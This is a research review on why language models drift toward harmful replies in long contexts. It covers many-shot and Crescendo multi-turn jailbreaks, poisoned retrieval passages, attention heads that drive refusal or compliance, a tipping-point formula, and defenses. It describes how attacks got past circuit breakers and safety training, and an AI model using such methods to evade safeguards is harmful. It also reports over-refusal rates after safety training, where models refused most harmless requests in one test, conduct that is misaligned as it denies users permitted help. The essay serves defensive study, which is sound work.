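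Zhang and colleagues draw their evidence from two studies of short additions to a prompt, not long conversations. In one, examples of non-standard Swahili made up less than 5% of the context and helped a model interpret the health concerns of Kenyan speakers. In the other, harmful passages made up less than 3% of the retrieved documents and led to toxic or false answers. Zhang and colleagues describe the response as smooth in the first study and abrupt in the second, but don't explain why one mechanism would produce both.

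### One bad document among twenty

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), who include some of the same researchers, report more detailed numbers in *Context Engineering for Trustworthiness*. They gave models a question with 20 short passages and replaced more and more of the good passages with bad ones, such as fake news or private information. GPT-4o gave the answers two scores from 0 to 100, one for agreement with a reference answer and one for absence of the bad content. The table shows the average of the two scores.

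| Bad passages out of 20 | Qwen2 | Phi-2 | Llama-3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.1 | 72.1 | 74.0 |
| 1 | 61.9 | 66.0 | 67.0 |
| 10 | 55.2 | 64.2 | 66.0 |
| 19 | 47.8 | 52.5 | 66.0 |

The first bad passage did by far the most damage of any single passage. It lowered Qwen2's score by 12.2 points, while the next 18 lowered it by about 0.8 each on average. Together, though, those 18 did more damage than the first, lowering the score by 14.1 points. Phi-2 showed the same pattern more strongly, and Llama-3.2 was the only model in which the damage nearly stopped after the first passage. In a similar test with computer code, GPT-3.5-Turbo's score fell from 100 to 90 when 5% of the code was faulty, and to 38 when 95% was.

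The scoring may account for part of the steep start. Repeating one false claim already removes much of an answer's cleanliness score, so further false claims can lower it less. GPT-4o may also have scored answers too low. In a separate test of Gemma-2-2B with a fixed mixture of good and bad passages, GPT-4o gave the answers 55.3 for cleanliness, while human judges gave them 70.0. The bad passages were also closely related to the question, so the first one may have mattered because it was relevant rather than because it was rare.

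Wang and colleagues fit an adapted version of the Rescorla–Wagner equation to this kind of curve. *V*ᵢ becomes the probability that the answer draws on passages of type *i*, *λ* is 1, and a constant *γ* sets how strongly the types compete:

Δ*V*ᵢ = *α*ᵢ*β*(1 − *V*ᵢ − *γ*Σ*V*ⱼ)

Here the sum covers only the other types. Because the probabilities add up to 1, that sum is 1 − *V*ᵢ, and the equation simplifies to

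Δ*V*ᵢ = *α*ᵢ*β*(1 − *γ*)(1 − *V*ᵢ)

The paper divides by (1 − *γ*) where it should multiply. The error doesn't affect the fitted curves, since the constants merge into one number either way, but it hides a problem with the adapted equation. In the standard model *γ* is 1, so multiplying by (1 − *γ*) makes the right side zero, and no passage would ever change anything. The adapted equation works only when *γ* is below 1, and then it has a form that any quantity that grows toward a ceiling might follow.

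The rule by itself also doesn't favor rare text. If a model applies it to one passage at a time, with *k* as the merged constant, each bad passage moves *V* for bad content a fraction *k* of the way toward 1, and each good passage moves it the same fraction of the way back toward 0. Wang and colleagues rotated the passages through every position, so the effect of order averages out. With *k* at 0.2 and *V* starting at 0, one bad passage in 20 ends up with 4.9% of the influence and ten end up with 49%, which is roughly their share of the passages.

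The curve starts steeply only if the bad passages have a larger *k* than the good ones. If *k* is 0.8 for bad passages and 0.2 for good ones, a single bad passage gets about 20% of the influence and ten get about 80%. The curve then looks like the one in the experiments, but only because the bad passages were more noticeable to begin with. The equation can describe that difference but doesn't explain where it comes from.

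### Rare text against repeated text

The claim that rare text outweighs repeated text is compatible with the many-shot experiments, where hundreds of similar examples succeeded and one or two usually failed. An early example can have more effect than any later one but much less than the later ones combined. In the worked example for the Bayesian account, the first example adds 1 to the log-odds and the thirty-sixth adds only 0.08, but the model reaches the threshold only after all 36.

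The experiments also varied different things. Anil and colleagues increased the amount of harmful text while nearly everything in the context was harmful. Wang and colleagues kept the total at 20 passages and changed the share that was bad. Each bad passage they added replaced a good one, so the damage could have come from gaining bad passages or from losing good ones.

Neither design tests the prediction that matters most for long conversations, that the same odd message has more effect when more ordinary text comes before it. An experimenter could place one bad passage after 5, 20 or 100 harmless ones, always next to the question. The passage's influence should grow as it becomes rarer if conditioning is right, but shrink if dilution matters more, as detection did when Chen and colleagues surrounded harmful passages with neutral filler. Repeating the test with weaker and stronger versions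 of the bad passage would show whether the harmless text had caused sensitization.

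## Explanations specific to transformers, and where they differ from priming

Theories of priming describe how people respond, so they don't explain which part of a transformer might make a late message more powerful. In open models, researchers can look for that part by switching components off or amplifying them and seeing how the replies change. Most of this work concerns attention heads, which run in parallel within each transformer layer and each weight the earlier tokens differently.

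### Heads that carry a pattern forward

An induction head continues sequences that have appeared before. If a transcript contains "Sydney loves you" and the latest word is "Sydney" again, the head puts most of its attention weight on the word that followed last time, which makes "loves" more likely. Induction heads could have helped keep the Bing chatbot repeating its three closing questions, since each repetition added another sequence to continue.

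Other heads work more abstractly. After examples such as "hot, cold" and "big, small", they produce a list of numbers, called a task vector or function vector, that represents the task of giving the opposite. Adding this vector to the activations for a prompt with no examples can make the model do the task. It resembles the steering vectors of Bigelow and colleagues, except that the model produces it from the context.

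Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 older models with up to 7 billion weights. They gave each model ten examples of a task, replaced the output of selected heads with its average, and measured how much accuracy fell. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy much more than removing induction heads. Some heads do both jobs, so Yin and Steinhardt repeated the test while leaving the top heads of the other kind intact. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads then reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Induction heads mattered more for a different measure, how much better a model predicts the 500th token of an ordinary text than the 50th.

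This is good causal evidence about learning a task from examples, but weaker evidence about conversations that go wrong, because Yin and Steinhardt did not remove heads from a model that had drifted into a persona. If function-vector heads sustain a persona, removing them late in such a conversation should bring back the model's usual replies. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that induction heads detect a pattern and then activate neurons that enforce repetition, but this is still a hypothesis.

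One result comes close to priming. GPT-2 normally places the Eiffel Tower in Paris, but after the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago" it answers Chicago. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) tested this on almost 22,000 facts with GPT-2, Gemma and Llama 2 in *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?* They told the model up to five times not to think of a wrong answer. The more times they repeated the instruction, the more often the wrong answer became more likely than the right one. Words related to the wrong answer also had this effect, so the models weren't just copying.

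Jiang and colleagues explain this as associative memory. Attention combines the words in the context, and a matrix of learned weights maps the result to the word most closely associated with it. They proved that a one-layer transformer can solve a simplified version of this problem. Their account is similar to Ratcliff and McKoon's compound cues, in which people respond to the familiarity of a combination of words, so the priming and transformer explanations of this effect may be nearly the same.

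### Attention spread over a long text

An attention head's weights always add up to 1, so any weight on new tokens leaves less for the old ones. If a head spread its attention evenly, a 100-token system prompt would get half of it in a 200-token transcript but only 1% in a 10,000-token one. Early instructions would then lose influence as the conversation grew.

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, both long out of date. They gave each of two copies of a chatbot its own instruction, such as always replying in French, and had the copies talk to each other for eight rounds. At each round, they replaced the latest message with a fixed test question and checked whether the answer followed the instruction. Across 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B gradually stopped following its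 own instruction and began to adopt its partner's.

The researchers also tracked one attention head in a smaller Llama 2 model. The share of its attention that went to the instruction fell sharply from one turn to the next but stayed nearly level within each reply. If attention were spread evenly, each new token would lower the share slightly, whoever wrote it, so the share would also fall within replies. Their mathematical explanation is that the model's own words stay close to directions already present in the context, while a user's words can bring in new ones.

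Li and colleagues say only that the model's attention to the instruction and its obedience declined together. Artificially raising that attention helped the model keep following the instruction, so attention can affect obedience, but this doesn't prove that falling attention caused the original drift.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) reports evidence against a simple version of this explanation. Wrapping a harmful request in other text drew the model's attention toward that text, but the size of this effect was no different when the model complied than when it refused.

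Like other kinds of forgetting, attention spread thin can't by itself explain a new theme such as the Bing chatbot's declarations of love. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) similarly distinguishes between lasting instructions that lose influence, useful text buried in irrelevant history, and earlier errors that interfere with later replies. Only the earlier errors add something new that could push the model in a particular direction.

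### Safety training at the start of a reply

Safety training seems to change the first few tokens of a reply far more than the rest, according to earlier work summarized in *ShallowDefend* (2026). *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a reason. If a training example begins with "I can't help with that," the model would continue with a refusal anyway, so the remaining words teach it little. The same reasoning implies that a reply can also go wrong later, if harmful text appears there and the model continues it.

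Safety training still has some effect on the later tokens of an unsafe reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how far it lowers each token's log-probability. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, ordinary training lowered it by 3.3 on average, which makes a typical token about 27 times less likely. Presenting the training examples in a different order increased the reduction to 9.0.

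This weakness explains why a reply that starts badly tends to continue badly, but not why the tenth reply should start worse than the first, since the model can refuse in the first tokens of each reply. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), inserting the marker that opens the assistant's turn partway through a harmful reply made refusals stronger. The internal signal of harm at that marker also grew as the reply got longer. So more context can make a model better at recognizing harm if the harm is already visible in the text.

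Training could explain a decline over many turns only if it were also concentrated on short conversations. The best evidence for this comes from circuit breakers, a defense that retrains a model's internal activations on harmful single exchanges. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) tested it against Crescendo, an attack that escalates gradually over a conversation. Crescendo succeeded 64.2% of the time against the original Llama 3 8B and 54.2% with circuit breakers. The defense's developers had reported an average success rate of 3.8% for single-turn attacks not used in its training. The gap suggests that the protection transfers poorly to conversations, but the Crescendo attacker also had more chances, since it could take up to ten turns and back up ten times.

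### Continuing against refusing

A language model first learns to continue text, and safety training then teaches it to refuse instead in some cases. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads that promote continuation or refusal in Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They compared harmful prompts that the models usually refused with slightly rearranged versions that the models answered more often. They copied the activation of one head at a time from the run on the rearranged prompt into the run on the original, and measured how much the output changed. In Llama, most heads had almost no effect.

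They then set the output of each important head to zero. If the model gave harmful answers more often, they classified the head as a safety head, and if less often, as a continuation head. These labels only restate the result, so a second test is more convincing. Multiplying the output of three safety heads by five cut the success rate of one set of harmful requests to Llama from 16% to 4.4%, a shift of about −1.4 in log-odds. Doing the same to three continuation heads raised it from 16% to 64.2%, a shift of about +2.2. In a related test, steering with randomly chosen heads had little effect.

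The safety heads seem to serve different functions in the two models. Switching off Llama's safety heads cut the share of harmful requests it recognized as harmful from 89% to 51.5%. In Qwen, the share stayed at 97.1%, which suggests that its safety heads mostly produce the refusal. The replies were at most 32 tokens long, so the success rates measure whether a model started to comply more than how harmful a full answer would be. Deng and colleagues left multi-turn jailbreaks for future work.

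Other studies of attention heads have had mixed results. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that models went from refusing to complying as researchers intervened on more harm-related heads. But in *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026), removing up to 20 apparent safety heads undid at most one refusal in each of three models. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, completely removing selected heads reduced compliance with jailbreaks, while weakening or strengthening them had small and inconsistent effects.

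A threshold could explain some of this disagreement. A plain harmful request leaves a model so far on the refusing side that even a sizable shift in log-odds barely changes how often it complies. Removing the same heads could have a visible effect once a jailbreak has moved the model closer to the threshold. If ordinary conversation also moves it closer, removing a safety head should affect compliance more with each turn, even if the head's contribution to the log-odds stays constant.

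### A formula for the tipping point

In *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025), Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University, introduced a formula intended to calculate when a model's output will switch from good to bad. It describes a single attention head that represents each word or phrase as a vector. The dot product of two vectors measures how well they match.

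At each step, the head averages the vectors of everything written so far, giving more weight to items that match the latest one. The next output is whichever candidate best matches this average. Let *A* be the prompt, *B* a good output and *D* a bad one. The number of good outputs before the first bad one is

*n*\* = (*A*·*B* − *A*·*D*) *e*^(*A*·*B*) / [(*B*·*D* − *B*·*B*) *e*^(*B*·*B*)]

rounded up to a whole number. The top of the fraction is how strongly the prompt favors the good output. The bottom is how strongly each good output favors the bad one. It may seem odd that a good output could favor a bad one, but this happens if *D* points in roughly the same direction as *B* and is longer.

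Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations*, give a two-dimensional example in which the prompt is *A* = (0.383, −0.321), the good output is *B* = (0.820, 0) and the bad output is *D* = (0.866, 0.500). The prompt matches the good output better than the bad one (0.314 against 0.171), but the good output matches the bad one slightly better than it matches itself (0.710 against 0.672). After weighting, the prompt gives the good output a lead of 0.196, and each good output then reduces that lead by 0.074.

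| Good outputs so far | Lead from the prompt | Lost to good outputs | Lead left | Next output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.196 | 0.074 | 0.122 | Good |
| 2 | 0.196 | 0.148 | 0.048 | Good |
| 3 | 0.196 | 0.222 | −0.026 | Bad |

Dividing 0.196 by 0.074 gives 2.65, which rounds up to 3. The first bad output makes the next one bad too, because *D* matches itself better than it matches *B*. This sudden change is deterministic, since the head always picks the best match.

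Each additional item in the prompt adds one term to the top of the fraction. Stating *A* twice doubles the lead and delays the switch until after six good outputs. An item at right angles to both *B* and *D* adds nothing, so Johnson and Huo predict that saying "please" and "thank you" to a chatbot makes almost no difference. With the vectors above, one earlier bad item would add −0.590, which is about three times the size of the prompt's lead and would make the output bad from the start. The terms add up much like evidence in the Bayesian account, except that later examples are not discounted.

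The model switches from good to bad outputs because the prompt's share of attention shrinks relative to that of the good outputs, each of which slightly favors the bad output. Johnson and Huo describe the cause as attention "spreading so thin it suddenly snaps", which is only partly right. Neutral text also spreads attention more thinly, but it lowers the scores of the good and bad outputs in proportion, so it never changes which is higher.

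### What the derivation leaves out

The basic formula ignores word order. It also omits the learned matrices that transform vectors before the head compares them, the normalization step that rescales vectors, and the network that processes each token after attention. If rescaling gave all vectors the same length, nothing could match *B* better than *B* itself, and a delayed switch would be impossible. The learned matrices could make it possible again, but the result would then depend on parts that the formula omits.

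*Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) adds these parts to a small simulated head. Across 50 versions with different random weights, the first bad output came at about step 5, compared with step 4 for the simple head. This shows that the switch can survive in a complete transformer layer, but because the weights were random, we can't tell from this test how training affects it.

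In *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, Huo and Johnson (2026) extended the theory to many layers. With one layer, their theory reduces to the original formula. In their simplified model, extra layers delay the switch because each one adds some of the prompt back in. They also compared the theory with seven real models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, ranging from 124 million to 12 billion parameters. They asked each model whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous and whether it is fun to hurt people. They obtained *B* and *D* by averaging the second-to-last layer's activations for six good phrases and six bad ones.

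The theory correctly predicted whether the switch would be immediate or delayed in 19 of 21 cases. It did so without any constants fitted to the individual models, which is a strength, but the test was easy in other ways. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) reports an earlier comparison of six of these models, in which the formula was right in 16 of 18 cases. Always guessing an immediate switch would have been right in 13. Classifying a switch as delayed is also much easier than predicting when it will happen.

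The comparison was also partly circular, because the researchers used the same internal vectors to predict the switch and to detect it. A separate check of the sentences' meaning matched the vectors in 16 of 18 cases. Both disagreements involved negation. "The Earth is not flat" has a good meaning, but the model's activations for it are close to those for the bad phrases. Jiang and colleagues found a similar problem with "not in Chicago."

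All seven models date from 2023 or earlier, and none was trained to refuse harmful requests. Johnson and Huo note that GPT-2 switches without such training, so the training can't be necessary for switching. But a modern chatbot may switch for a different reason, and we can't learn what overcomes a refusal by studying models that never learned to refuse.

### From one reply to many turns

The original formula predicts when a model's output will switch from good to bad within a single reply, given a fixed prompt. In a conversation, the user adds something new after each reply, so anyone applying the formula has to recalculate after every message. Future messages are unknown, and one of them might cause the switch by itself. A switch after three good sentences in one reply is therefore not equivalent to a switch after three good replies.

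Johnson and Huo tried to close this gap with records of real conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The records included 207,443 assistant replies. They used existing labels of each message's content to estimate what raised the odds that the next reply would be bad. The odds ratio was 4.7 for a larger share of earlier bad content and 2.7 for a bad user message just before the reply. For conversation length it was 1.04, which is compatible with no effect.

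This fits the many-shot experiments in which content mattered more than length. But the data are observational, and a user with a persistent false belief can cause bad replies throughout a conversation even if the early ones don't cause the late ones. The odds ratios are also hard to rank because each depends on its predictor's units. And the analysis used message labels, so it didn't test whether the models' internal vectors behaved as the formula requires.

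Johnson and Huo say that no competing account predicts this ordering. The Bayesian account comes close, because it treats earlier bad replies as evidence for a persona and neutral turns as no evidence. A formula that adds up past content will usually give a similar result, whether or not attention works as they describe.

### How a model represents a gradual request

Bullwinkel and colleagues studied models' internal activations during actual multi-turn jailbreaks. They took five successful Crescendo conversations and kept the final harmful reply the same while varying how many of the preceding turns the model received. To measure how the model represented the words of that reply, they trained small classifiers on its activations for single exchanges. The classifiers could distinguish harmful exchanges from harmless ones more than 99% of the time.

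The classifiers labeled fewer words of the same harmful reply as harmful when the context contained more turns, both in the original Llama 3 8B and in the version with circuit breakers. The largest drop usually came when the researchers added just one earlier exchange. When they replaced the whole conversation with a direct request, the share of words labeled harmful rose substantially. The reply was identical each time, so the difference must have come from the text before it.

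Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that each message looks harmless enough to keep the model's activations in a "benign" region, where the model doesn't refuse. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that their classifiers may have detected some other difference between single exchanges and conversations. They also studied only successful attacks. An experimenter could test whether the benign activations cause the model to comply by pushing them back toward the harmful region and seeing whether the model refuses.

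The sharp early drop resembles the STAR readings, where most of the change came at the first turn. Neither result looks like a gradual change over many turns. The early drop may occur partly because some final messages, such as short follow-up questions, make little sense without the previous exchange.

The researchers also tested whether the model's own replies matter. When they put the whole history into a single user message, without the markers that identify the assistant's turns, the readings were almost the same and the jailbreak generally still worked. When they blocked attention to the assistant's earlier replies but left the user's messages visible, the share of words labeled harmful rose clearly in some conversations and barely changed in others. So the content of earlier replies can matter even if it makes little difference who appears to have written them.

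### What each account predicts

The three kinds of explanation often make the same predictions, as the table shows. "Priming" means applying the human theories to models unchanged, and "Bayesian" means the basic account in which each turn counts as separate evidence about a persona.

| Test | Priming | Bayesian | Transformer mechanisms | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add neutral filler | Weakens an earlier prime | No effect | Early instructions weaken; no effect in the one-head formula | Run: raised compliance in some 2024 models, had little effect in most newer ones |
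| Shuffle the earlier turns | Changes the effect, because recent turns matter more | No effect | Disrupts sequences; no effect in the one-head formula | Run: compliance fell in the STAR study, but the story also stopped making sense |
| Put more text between the earlier material and the cue | Effect fades, at a rate that depends on the kind of priming | No effect | Effect fades as attention shifts; no effect in the one-head formula | Partly run: repeated words kept their effect in base models but lost some in most instruct models |
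| Change who appears to have spoken | Little effect | Large effect if only the assistant's words are evidence about its persona | Little effect if heads match content; larger if they rely on turn markers | Run on five conversations: almost no change in the readings of Bullwinkel and colleagues |
| Remove the model's own replies | Weaker effect | Weaker effect if the replies fit the persona | Weaker effect, with less text to continue | Run: mixed results in jailbreaks, fewer carried-over errors in ordinary chats |
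| Start a fresh transcript | Some effects could last for days | Returns to the prior | Returns to the baseline | Return guaranteed with fixed weights and no hidden history |

The fresh-transcript test rules out an exact equivalent of long-lasting human priming, such as the foot-in-the-door effect, but it can't distinguish the Bayesian account from the transformer mechanisms. Removing the model's own replies can't distinguish them either, because the effect should weaken under all three accounts.

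Changing who makes a remark could be more informative. In the Bayesian account, a cruel remark should be stronger evidence of the assistant's character if the assistant made it than if the user did. Bullwinkel and colleagues' result seems to count against this, but they measured how harmful the final reply appeared in the model's internal representations, not which persona the model had adopted. Their combined message might also have contained clues about who said what. A better test would attribute the same remarks to the assistant, the user or a quoted document across many conversations, then send the same series of weaker and stronger cues.

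### Where the accounts still conflict

Some of these accounts may answer different questions. David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, distinguished between what a system computes and the machinery that carries out the computation. The Bayesian formula could describe how the probability of a persona changes with the context, and function-vector heads could be the machinery that computes this change, so finding such heads wouldn't refute the formula.

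This division works only if the mechanism produces the totals that the Bayesian formula predicts. If early evidence loses influence just because it is far away, the basic formula gets the behavior wrong, in addition to failing to explain the mechanism. Its defenders could add a discount for distance, but they would need to justify it. Old evidence might deserve less weight because people change their minds during a conversation. Li and colleagues' attention measurements suggest a less rational reason, since the share of attention on the instruction fell between turns even though the instruction still applied.

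The explanations conflict most clearly over the effect of good behavior. In the Bayesian account, every polite reply is evidence that the assistant is polite, so it should move the model further from the threshold. Priming also predicts that good behavior will continue. In the tipping-point formula, however, every good output brings the bad one closer when a delayed switch is possible. The evidence from conversations mostly supports the prediction that good behavior continues. Inserting refusals made later compliance less likely in the STAR study, and Simhi and colleagues found that refusals tend to persist.

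Johnson and Huo could answer that in those cases the good output matches itself better than it matches the bad one, which their formula also allows. Because the formula can fit either result after the fact, a fair test would require measuring the vectors first, predicting which conversations will stay good, and only then varying the number of good replies.

The mechanisms would also change the curve of behavior against cue strength in different ways. Suppose a safety instruction supplies −3 of the −6 log-odds in the worked example. If a long conversation halves the instruction's influence, the total rises to −4.5 and the threshold falls from 6 to 4.5, which is an additive shift. But if the extra text draws attention away from the cue and cuts its effect to a quarter, the threshold rises from 6 to 24, and the long conversation makes the model harder to tip.

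Attention could also produce sensitization, if earlier turns led an attention head to give the cue more weight than it would in a fresh conversation. Priming researchers might say the context made the cue more noticeable, and a Bayesian might say it changed what the cue means. An experimenter could test this by sending the same cue after short and long histories and recording each head's weight on it, then repeating the comparison with those weights kept the same in both cases. If the cue's extra effect after the long history disappeared, attention would be the cause.

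## Defenses and the explanations behind them

If earlier turns push a model toward erratic behavior, a developer can remove some of those turns, add text that pushes the other way, retrain the model, limit its activations, or have another program check its replies. Each defense assumes something about what causes the behavior. But a defense can work for reasons its designers didn't have in mind, so its success only modestly supports their explanation. The usual side effect is over-refusal, in which a model becomes so cautious that it refuses harmless requests.

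### Removing part of the context

If the transcript acts as evidence for a persona or a habit, the simplest defense is to start a fresh session, which removes all of that evidence. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) begin with a chatbot that keeps suggesting the same failed fix for a bug until the user opens a new chat and gets one that works. To measure the effect, they inserted wrong answers into conversations as the model's own earlier replies. The accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on spatial reasoning problems dropped by an average of 37%. In three small open models, the drop ranged from 10% to 42% after one wrong reply and from 24% to 62% after five, so a fresh session should help more after several failures than after one.

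The drawback is that the user loses everything else in the conversation. When Huang and colleagues gave models only the latest message from real chats, the answers became substantially worse. Keeping only the most recent exchange often worked as well as keeping the full history and used about an eighth of the text. The researchers also trained a small classifier to predict whether the model needs its earlier replies to answer each new message.

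*The Cost of Conversation* compares several fixes on the same 3,218 questions about videos. The clues to each answer were spread over several turns. The table shows the average accuracy.

| Model | Full history | Replies deleted | Replies changed to "Noted." | Full question repeated at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.6% | 50.8% | 47.1% | 46.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 35.1% | 45.1% | 42.5% | 46.8% |
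| InternVL3.5-14B | 40.4% | 52.5% | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 22.4% | 24.8% | 21.7% | 25.8% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 20.8% | 27.1% | 7.9% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.2% | 53.8% | 55.1% | 50.4% |

In the five open models, hiding the replies while keeping every other token at its original position helped about as much as deleting them, so moving the remaining text closer together probably doesn't explain most of the benefit of deletion. Changing each reply to "Noted." helped four models but cut Kimi-VL-A3B's accuracy by more than half, perhaps because the model continued the pattern of empty replies. Bland replies are still context, so they are not a perfectly neutral substitute in experiments.

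Users can do something similar without special software by opening a new chat and putting everything into one message. Across 18 models, accuracy was 97% of its level with an ordinary single prompt when one message listed all the clues, and 75% when the clues were spread over several turns.

### When a summary keeps the problem

Summarizing a conversation is a compromise between keeping its full history and starting fresh. In Huang and colleagues' tests, replacing each earlier reply with one sentence shortened the typical new answer by about a quarter, because the models repeated themselves less. But the model under test wrote the summaries, so a false claim or an intimate tone could have carried over into them. The researchers scored answers for quality and relevance, so they might not have detected a persona that persisted through the summaries.

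A short summary can still preserve most of the danger. In the earlier worked example, an hour of intimate conversation added 5 to log-odds of −6. If a one-page summary kept 4 of those 5 units, the chance that the model would declare love with no cue would be 12%, compared with 27% after the full conversation and 0.25% in a fresh one. Jain and colleagues' results suggest this worry is realistic, since short memory profiles increased agreement with the user more than full conversations did in three of their five models.

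A safer summary would probably record the task, the facts and the user's decisions, and leave out how the user and the assistant have been talking to each other.

### Adding evidence on the other side

A developer can add text that favors the normal behavior instead of deleting anything. Anil and colleagues tested two versions of this defense against a jailbreak prompt with 205 harmful examples, using requests about deception. The attack succeeded 61% of the time without a defense, 54% with examples of refusals added at the start, and 2% with warnings about jailbreaks placed before and after the prompt. The refusals lowered the log-odds of success by about 0.3, and the warnings lowered them by about 4.3.

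The refusals' weak effect is unsurprising if examples act as evidence. With the constants from the Bayesian worked example, ten refusals against 205 harmful answers would reduce the evidence from 14.3 to 14.0. A warning, unlike another example, tells the model how to interpret all the examples. One warning also came right after the harmful request, so it may have worked because it was close to the reply. Testing each warning separately would help distinguish these explanations.

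The drop to 2% is one of the largest effects of any defense covered here, but it was measured on one old model, with one kind of request and an attack that nobody had adapted to get past the warning. Anil and colleagues left the warning's side effects to later work. For example, a model that reads a warning about manipulation with every message might become suspicious of ordinary users.

Reminding the model of its original instructions is a milder defense, and it helped in *Drift No More?* and in Hankache and colleagues' experiment. Reminders suit a model that has lost track of its instructions better than one that has adopted a new persona.

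### Training that moves the starting point

Safety training lowers the probability of a harmful answer before the conversation begins, so the context has further to push. Anil and colleagues tested how well this works against many-shot jailbreaks, using their power law:

−log *P* = *C* × *n*⁻ᵅ + *K*

Like ordinary safety training, training on the attack itself raised *C*, whether the model imitated good replies or was rewarded for them. Neither kind of training lowered *α*, which sets how quickly the model learns from more examples, and *K* stayed about the same.

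Returning to the invented values used earlier (*C* = 20, *α* = 1, *K* = 0) shows why this matters.

| Effect of training | Examples needed for a 50% chance of the harmful answer |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| Doubles *C* to 40 | 58 |
| Halves *α* to 0.5 | About 830 |
| Raises *K* to 2.3 | No number is enough, since the chance never exceeds about 10% |

Raising *C* gives a limited margin of safety. A longer prompt can use it up, and so can combining the examples with a second jailbreak.

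The likely reason *α* didn't change is that training altered the model's default answer but not how much it learned from examples. After enough targeted training, examples of good behavior no longer made good answers more likely, because the model already gave them by default, but harmful examples still had their old effect. In the Bayesian switching-point equation, this corresponds to lowering the baseline without changing the weight of the evidence. Users want models to learn from examples, and Anil and colleagues point out that if the same circuits are responsible for this learning and for the attack, it may be hard to suppress the attack without harming the learning.

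Ackerman and Panickssery got a better result with Llama-3.1-8B in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025). They trained it on about 4,000 examples, including ordinary conversations, number puzzles and long runs of bad replies that ended in a good one. They also tested input sanitization, a defense in which the company running the model removes the special markers for the assistant's turns from user input, so an attacker has to invent fake ones. The table shows how many replies two judge models considered appropriate, on average, after the longest prompts tested.

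| Test set | No defense | Sanitization | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 55% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Questions that invite insults | 4% | 37% | 99% | 99% |

The training also greatly flattened the power law, which Anil and colleagues had not managed to do. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference to training on prompts with fake markers, but prompt length is another possible reason. They trained on prompts with 8 to 65 examples and tested with at most 48, whereas Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 and tested on up to 30. The curve may stay flat only at lengths used in training. Ackerman and Panickssery used prompts of at most 8,192 tokens, while Kim and colleagues ran the same model on prompts of up to 128,000. Ackerman and Panickssery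 project that jailbreaks from the first set would work again at around 256 examples.

The training did little harm on most tests. The trained model refused fewer harmless requests, learned a new task from examples equally well, and scored 7.73 instead of 7.85 on a test of conversation, a difference that could easily be chance. But after long friendly exchanges, one judge preferred the original model's reply 52% of the time and the trained model's 23%. The other judge preferred the original even more strongly. Ackerman and Panickssery found no inappropriate replies in these exchanges and attribute the preference to a change in style. Still, long harmless chats are where most users would notice a change.

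Sanitization can't help in an ordinary long conversation, because the model really did write the earlier replies.

### Training on whole conversations

Many-shot training doesn't cover attacks in which the user escalates gradually. *ShallowDefend* compares several ways of training models on multi-turn attacks, using the same conversations for each. In its own method, the model first writes a short assessment of the user's intent, then states whether it will comply or refuse, and then replies. Training rewards the model when its decision on the last turn is correct, which is easy to check because the researchers know which conversations are harmful.

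The table shows the average share of safe replies on five sets of attacks and how often the models refused harmless requests in two tests. Those tests use requests that resemble harmful ones, so the models should refuse harmless requests less often in everyday use.

| Model and training | Safe replies to attacks | Harmless requests refused, XSTest | Harmless requests refused, XSB |
|---|---|---|---|
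| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 59.9% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation of safe replies | 75.9% | 14.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, X-Boundary | 86.3% | 16.8% | 50.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, *ShallowDefend* | 90.4% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 46.1% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, imitation of safe replies | 59.9% | 17.6% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, X-Boundary | 64.6% | 18.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, *ShallowDefend* | 93.4% | 26.4% | 56.8% |

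Both trained models refused more than half of the harmless requests in XSB, though the paper describes the loss of helpfulness as modest. In Llama, training raised the log-odds of a safe reply to an attack by about 1.8, and the log-odds of refusing a harmless request by about 0.8 in XSTest and 1.0 in XSB. The model therefore learned to distinguish harmful conversations from harmless ones to some extent, but it also became more cautious overall. The trained Llama still gave safe replies to jailbreaks written by people only 58.5% of the time.

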